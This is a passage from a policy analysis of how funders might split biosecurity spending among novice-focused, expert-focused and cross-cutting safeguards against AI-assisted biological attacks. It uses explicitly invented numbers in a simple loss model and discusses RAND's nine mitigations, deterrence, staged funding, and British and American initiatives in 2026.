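An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spreads. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the seriousness of such a hazard depends on who the attackers are. If researchers expect only a few highly skilled attackers, they can often share facts that are easy to discover, because those attackers probably know them already. If they expect many unskilled attackers, publishing even those facts can be risky, because many of these people would never have found them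 alone.

That creates a problem for research on the two channels. A detailed account of where AI helps novices is most dangerous to publish if novices are the main threat, and researchers are still trying to find out whether they are. Until they know, they have reason to treat the details as if novices were the main threat. Lewis and colleagues also favour caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, though they add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

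Publicity can do harm even when it gives no details. Lewis and colleagues write that al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. News that AI had made novices far more capable might similarly tempt people who had never considered an attack.

Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which scientists withheld data about a discovery because existing treatments appeared not to work against it. Fewer laboratories could then study it, and when others eventually examined samples, their results contradicted the original finding. A wrong result about AI uplift could go uncorrected for just as long if it were kept secret, and funders might use it to divide money in the meantime.

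A funder choosing a split needs success rates and their margins of error, but not details of which tasks AI helped with or which questions worked best. Researchers could publish these figures and give the detailed records only to vetted scientists, developers and governments. Access to participants' conversations and notebooks from the novice trial let outside scientists correct part of the original account. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging the hazard before the work begins, so a trial team should agree on what it will publish before it sees the results.

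The calculation can also include the risk of publishing a study. In the running example, the 80% study would lose all its value if publishing it raised the untreated novice loss by about 34%, while a 3% rise would be enough for the 60% study. A weak study that reveals much about how attackers could succeed may therefore do more harm than good, even if it costs nothing to run.

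## Building a portfolio that covers both channels

Cross-cutting safeguards, such as screening genetic orders, are useful whichever channel is larger. Their share of the budget should depend on how strong they are compared with the focused safeguards they would replace.

### How strong a cross-cutting safeguard has to be

Let x, y and z be the budget shares for novice-focused, expert-focused and cross-cutting safeguards, which add up to 1. Let c measure the strength of cross-cutting spending, as a and b do for the other two. The loss is then

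loss = N·e^(−ax − cz) + E·e^(−by − cz)

Nobody appears to have published this calculation for novices and experts, and the numbers are again invented.

Suppose the funder has a small sum s to spend on the two focused kinds, and wants it to cut both losses in the same proportion. It should give b/(a+b) of the sum to novice-focused safeguards and a/(a+b) to expert-focused ones. The novice exponent then grows by a × b/(a+b) × s, and the expert exponent grows by b × a/(a+b) × s, which is the same amount. Spending the same sum on cross-cutting safeguards would add c × s to both exponents. As long as the funder is using both focused kinds, the cross-cutting safeguard is therefore the better buy if

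c > ab/(a + b)

With a = b = 3, the threshold is 1.5. A cross-cutting safeguard can be half as strong as the focused ones and still match them, because a funder who covers both channels with focused safeguards spends only half of each dollar on each kind. N and E do not appear in the condition, so the funder can apply it without knowing which channel is larger. The threshold is much lower if one kind of focused safeguard is weak, falling to 0.43 when b = 0.5.

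Suppose c is 2 and the two states are equally likely. Spending the whole budget on the cross-cutting safeguard then gives an expected loss of 1.83 (1.35 in state 1 and 2.30 in state 2), compared with 2.91 for the best split between novice-focused and expert-focused safeguards.

A funder who knew the true state could do a little better than the all-cross-cutting plan. In state 1 the best plan gives half the budget to novice-focused safeguards and half to cross-cutting ones, for a loss of 1.11. In state 2 it gives 69% to expert-focused safeguards and 31% to cross-cutting ones, for a loss of 1.62. The all-cross-cutting plan therefore has a regret of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.68 in state 2. Measured against the same best plans, the earlier minimax regret split of 0.43 has a largest regret of 1.58. Moving a tenth of the all-cross-cutting plan's budget to expert-focused safeguards would cut its largest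 regret from 0.68 to 0.50 and raise its expected loss only to 1.87.

Research on which channel is larger is worth much less to this funder. The value of learning the answer for certain falls from 1.35 to 0.46, and the value of the study that is right 80% of the time falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

### When one channel dominates

The case for cross-cutting spending weakens as the funder becomes more certain that one channel causes most of the harm. If novices caused all of it, a novice-focused dollar would cut the loss at a rate of 3 and a cross-cutting dollar at a rate of 2. To be the better choice, the cross-cutting safeguard would then need a rate above a, instead of above ab/(a+b).

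Moving the first dollar from cross-cutting to expert-focused safeguards is worthwhile only if bE is greater than c(N + E). With b = 3 and c = 2, experts must account for more than two-thirds of the expected untreated loss. The same threshold applies to the novices' share for novice-focused safeguards. At even odds, experts account for 63% of the loss, just below the threshold, so moving the dollar isn't worthwhile.

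| Probability of state 1 | Novice-focused | Expert-focused | Cross-cutting | Expected loss | Expected loss without cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 46% | 54% | 1.85 | 2.28 |
| 25% | 0 | 24% | 76% | 1.96 | 2.71 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.83 | 2.91 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.59 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 16% | 0 | 84% | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 1.11 | 1.34 |

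The cross-cutting option saves 1.08 at even odds but only about 0.2 when the funder is certain of either state.

Neither channel has to dominate. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, expects barriers for malicious actors to fall while the potential for harm grows. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly warns that agents working with biological tools may make dangerous capabilities both more accessible and more sophisticated. If both channels were large in the example, with N = 9 and E = 16, the cross-cutting safeguard would cut the loss to 3.38, compared with 5.36 for the best focused split. That gap is larger than in any row of the table.

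### Doubts about the strength of the safeguard

No one has measured c, so a funder who puts everything into one safeguard is betting on its value. If c is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is still 2, but the expected loss from spending everything on cross-cutting safeguards rises to 2.82, only slightly below the 2.91 from focused ones. The best plan is then to spend 55% on cross-cutting safeguards, 31% on expert-focused ones and 14% on novice-focused ones, for an expected loss of 2.55. Finding out the true value of c before spending would reduce the expected loss by another 0.76, so testing the cross-cutting safeguard would be a good use of research money.

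Fixed costs could also weaken the case for the cross-cutting safeguard. If setting it up used the first 20% of the budget, and no other safeguard had a set-up cost, the expected loss would be 2.73. If set-up used 25%, the loss would be 3.01, and the focused split would be better. DNA screening may have this problem, since in IFP's model it has almost no benefit until most suppliers take part.

Preparedness also helps against natural epidemics, through vaccines and disease surveillance, but the formula leaves out this benefit. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the cornerstone of defence against AI-related biological risk is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses already known to science. Suppose the funder also cares about natural epidemics, which cause 5 units of loss, and preparedness reduces that loss at the same rate c. The threshold for the first dollar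 then drops from 1.5 to about 0.55. A funder whose mandate covers only deliberate attacks cannot count this benefit, but a health ministry can.

### RAND's nine mitigations

The most developed plan of this kind is *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026), by Steph Guerra and five colleagues. It examines what different attackers can do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where safeguards could hinder them. It then selects nine mitigations that reinforce one another. The right-hand column sorts them by the terms used here, and that sorting is this report's judgement, not RAND's.

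| RAND's purpose | Number | Examples | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access to sensitive systems | Mostly novice-focused, though strict access rules also restrain experts |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Cross-cutting |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs | Cross-cutting |
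| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Cross-cutting, with the strongest deterrent effect on states |

By this count, two-thirds of the list is cross-cutting. RAND did not use a budget formula to choose the measures. Guerra said in a RAND (2026) podcast that the reason for having several layers is that an attacker could get around any one of them alone.

The strategy also covers different attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes six attacker profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources up to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to that of the United States. Guerra's team found a trade-off between disrupting attackers and deterring them. Lone attackers may fail if they cannot get information or materials, and ideologically driven non-state groups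 are also fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. State programmes are hard to block but easier to deter.

Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain suggests why obstacles reduce weak actors' success more than strong teams'. Suppose that, in the earlier five-step example, new obstacles cut the weak actors' chance at every step from 10% to 5% and the strong teams' chance from 90% to 80%. Expected successes by weak actors fall by 97%, from 1 to 0.03, while those by strong teams fall by 44%, from 5.9 to 3.3. Access controls therefore provide much of their benefit against novices, even when they apply to everyone.

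Detection covers some of what other safeguards miss. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main findings, an attacker who tries several AI models and buys from several suppliers may look harmless to each company. The companies can see the pattern only if they pool their records, and no single company or agency can build the system for that.

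Guerra's team considered only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million and estimated deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million. The team also concentrated on preventing a release. The same nine measures might not rank highest for a funder who worries about smaller attacks with known weapons, where novices may matter more.

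### Deterrence

Most of the safeguards described so far lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, while deterrence lowers the number of attempts. An attacker who weighs gains against punishment will go ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of achieving something worth 10 to it, and would suffer a penalty of 20 if others identified it as the source. The expected gain is 5, so the state attacks only if the chance of identification is below 25%.

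Preparedness lowers the chance of identification needed to deter the state. If faster detection and better vaccines halved what the state could gain, a 12.5% chance would be enough. Better forensic work and better medicine therefore strengthen each other. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence as well as a response to outbreaks. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, built a framework for American policy around the same idea.

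Deterrence also applies to attackers who don't need AI. In the earlier model of a group that can switch routes, refusals and account checks could not prevent the 2 units of harm the group could cause by hiring a specialist. That specialist and whoever pays them still face the threat of being identified.

Deterrence does little against people who would accept any punishment, however likely they are to be identified. It may also add little where states already hold back. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, judged large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Olvera reached a similar view in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, after interviewing laboratory professionals for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it has not yet much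 changed the choice between weapons. If they are right, a funder should expect a small return from deterring states further in normal times. That return could rise quickly in a war or if AI made biological weapons easier to control.

Another worry is that defence may not keep up after a release. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio, later one of Guerra's co-authors, and colleagues, who concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. If an outbreak moves faster than the response, preparedness takes away less of the attacker's gain, so c is lower for that part of the portfolio. This is a reason to fund preparedness alongside measures that act earlier, but a weak reason to drop it, because no earlier measure stops everyone.

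### Minimum shares

A funder can protect against its own overconfidence by fixing a minimum share for each channel. In the model without cross-cutting safeguards, a funder who feels sure of state 2 would give novice-focused safeguards only 4% of the budget. Requiring at least 20% for each channel would raise the loss from 1.79 to 2.00 if the funder is right, but cut it from 8.09 to 5.03 if the funder is wrong. The rule lowers the expected loss if the chance of being wrong is above about 7%. For a funder who feels sure of state 1, that threshold is only a little over 1%.

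Programmes have set-up costs, so the minimum for each channel should be enough to run at least one properly. Cross-cutting spending can serve as the minimum for both channels. If c = 2, spending a fifth of the budget this way cuts the losses from both channels by a third.

### Staged commitments

Staging means committing part of the money now and the rest when more is known. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, is doing this with two new AI research laboratories, although their subject is not biosecurity. Each receives about £8 million at first, and further money depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

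Staging makes sense mainly for spending that the funder cannot take back. Suppose every grant is permanent and the true state will become clear in a year. Without cross-cutting safeguards, holding back a fifth of the budget adds 1.02 to the loss during that year and saves 0.61 in each later year, so it breaks even after about 20 months. Holding back half adds 3.26 and saves 1.16 a year, so it breaks even after almost three years. Any real study would be imperfect, so breaking even would take longer.

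A funder should first fund the safeguards that appear in the best plans for both states. Without the cross-cutting option, those plans share only 17% of the budget, 4% for novice-focused safeguards and 13% for expert-focused ones. When c = 2, both plans include at least 31% for cross-cutting safeguards, so a funder can commit that much immediately whichever state is true. Holding back the last fifth of the budget is also less attractive in this case, since it adds 0.90 in the first year and saves only 0.24 a year afterwards.

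Some defences take so long to build that there is little room to stage the work. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures take more than four years, and Guerra's team argues that waiting until the danger is undeniable would mean acting too late.

### Triggers

A budget trigger is a rule, written in advance, that moves money when specific evidence appears. It has to state the amount and where the money comes from, and company thresholds don't state either.

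In the example with c = 2, the funder could keep the whole budget in cross-cutting safeguards until one channel exceeds two-thirds of the expected untreated loss. The allocation therefore stays the same while the chance of state 1 is between 45% and 82%. Starting at even odds, a study that is right 80% of the time and favours state 1 would raise the chance of state 1 to 80% and leave the budget unchanged. If the same study favoured state 2, 31% of the budget would move to expert-focused safeguards. Having such a range keeps the budget from changing after every new trial, and writing it down beforehand makes it harder for an advocate to reinterpret a disappointing result.

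Triggers work badly for slow projects. If a detection network takes four years to build and is funded only after the first alarming result, it will not be ready until four years after that result. Such projects should be funded in the first stage. Triggers suit measures that a developer or government can strengthen within weeks, such as filters and access rules. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) made a related recommendation in *Infinite Potential*, based on RAND exercises in which officials responded to an imagined AI-related biological crisis. They proposed early warning systems and better intelligence, with playbooks for using them.

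### What companies and governments were doing in 2026

AI developers mostly use triggers, which take the form of capability thresholds. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, strengthened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Acting while still uncertain makes a trigger early but causes some false alarms.

Used alone, this practice sets no minimum share of effort for the expert channel. Models reach the novice threshold first, so a company could leave the expert channel almost unguarded until the higher threshold. Anthropic has not done that, and its 2026 models have protections for both channels, which work like a minimum share. It also keeps protein design and other research-biology capabilities of its most capable model out of general access, Owens reports, even though Claude had just designed proteins that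 attach to 14 targets, an important step in drug development.

Vetted access also serves defenders. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

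WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports £165 million in public money, with £100 million for the laboratory and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. All of it is cross-cutting by the definitions used here, so Britain has made a large investment whose value does not depend on which channel is larger. The company contributions are less flexible because credits pay only for the use of the companies' own models, not for a vaccine factory or surveillance staff.

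The same package gives another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, as Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. That money can help show what models do for novices and experts, but the institute also studies many other dangers, so the two sums are not a deliberate split. Other British spending also fits the portfolio. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists a new vaccine manufacturing centre and planned investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition* (2026) reports that officials also credit a network of forensic laboratories with improving deterrence and attribution.

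American recommendations have a similar emphasis. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for investment in five areas: disease surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures, forensics and attribution, model evaluation and safeguards, and adaptive screening of genetic orders. Only one of these, model evaluation and safeguards, acts mainly inside AI systems. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) highlights seven strategies for their feasibility and impact, including surveillance, better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, and checks before DNA synthesis.

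Lists of this sort still don't give each item's strength and cost, though RAND and the organisation Helena have begun to fill the gap. In May 2026 they brought together 15 specialists to turn earlier proposals into plans with measures of success, resources and trade-offs, which RAND describes in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*. A funder would need numbers of that kind to estimate c.

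### Layers that fail together

The formula for the loss adds the exponents of the different safeguards, which assumes that each layer stops the same fraction of attempts regardless of whether the other layers have failed. Real layers can share a weakness. If three layers each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently, 0.8% of attempts get through. If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause disables all three, 5.8% get through, about seven times as many.

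Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 5.2%, while an equally strong layer without that weakness would lower it to 1.2%. The number of layers in a portfolio is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

Refusals, account monitoring and trusted access all depend on the same AI company, its engineers and its control of the model, while screening, disease surveillance and police work do not. Political decisions can also weaken several measures at once. According to RAND, several of its nine measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. When deciding what to fund next, a funder might count measures that depend on the same company or the same law as one layer.

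### The cost to legitimate research

Restrictions on data and tools could slow the science that produces vaccines. Owens quotes Guerra as saying that biological data is open because researchers use it for discovery and saving lives. Guerra favours tiers of access, in which legitimate scientists can still use the data most vulnerable to misuse. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra cites as a precedent the controlled access that already protects privacy in human genome data.

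The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. A genome archive grants access to particular datasets, while an AI model has to handle a wide range of questions. Someone also has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and independent researchers and those at small institutions may find it hardest to prove that they qualify.

A funder can include this harm to legitimate research in the loss. Suppose that spending the whole budget on expert-focused limits would do 2 units of harm, and a smaller share would do proportionately less. In the two-way model at even odds, the best share for novice-focused safeguards would then rise from 0.41 to 0.49. Preparedness does not require refusing anyone's questions, so counting the harm to research also strengthens the case for it.

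### Openly released models

Once developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, they can no longer enforce safety controls. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in capability to the leading commercial ones, and that their built-in safeguards offered little protection against a capable user. Guerra is unsure whether developers will ever build safeguards that resist tampering.

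Suppose half of the untreated loss in each channel came from people using open models, and all focused safeguards worked only on commercial ones. The best split between focused safeguards would then leave an expected loss of about 8.2 instead of 2.91. A cross-cutting safeguard that applied to everyone would reduce the loss to the same level with a strength of only 0.5.

Account monitoring covers both novices and experts, but it cannot detect misuse by someone running an open model on their own computer, because there is no account to monitor. Open models therefore strengthen the case for cross-cutting measures that act outside the AI system, such as screening, surveillance, forensics and medicine. Refusals and vetted access still matter for commercial models, especially when those models are well ahead of open ones. If open models catch up, money spent on refusals buys less protection against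 both groups.
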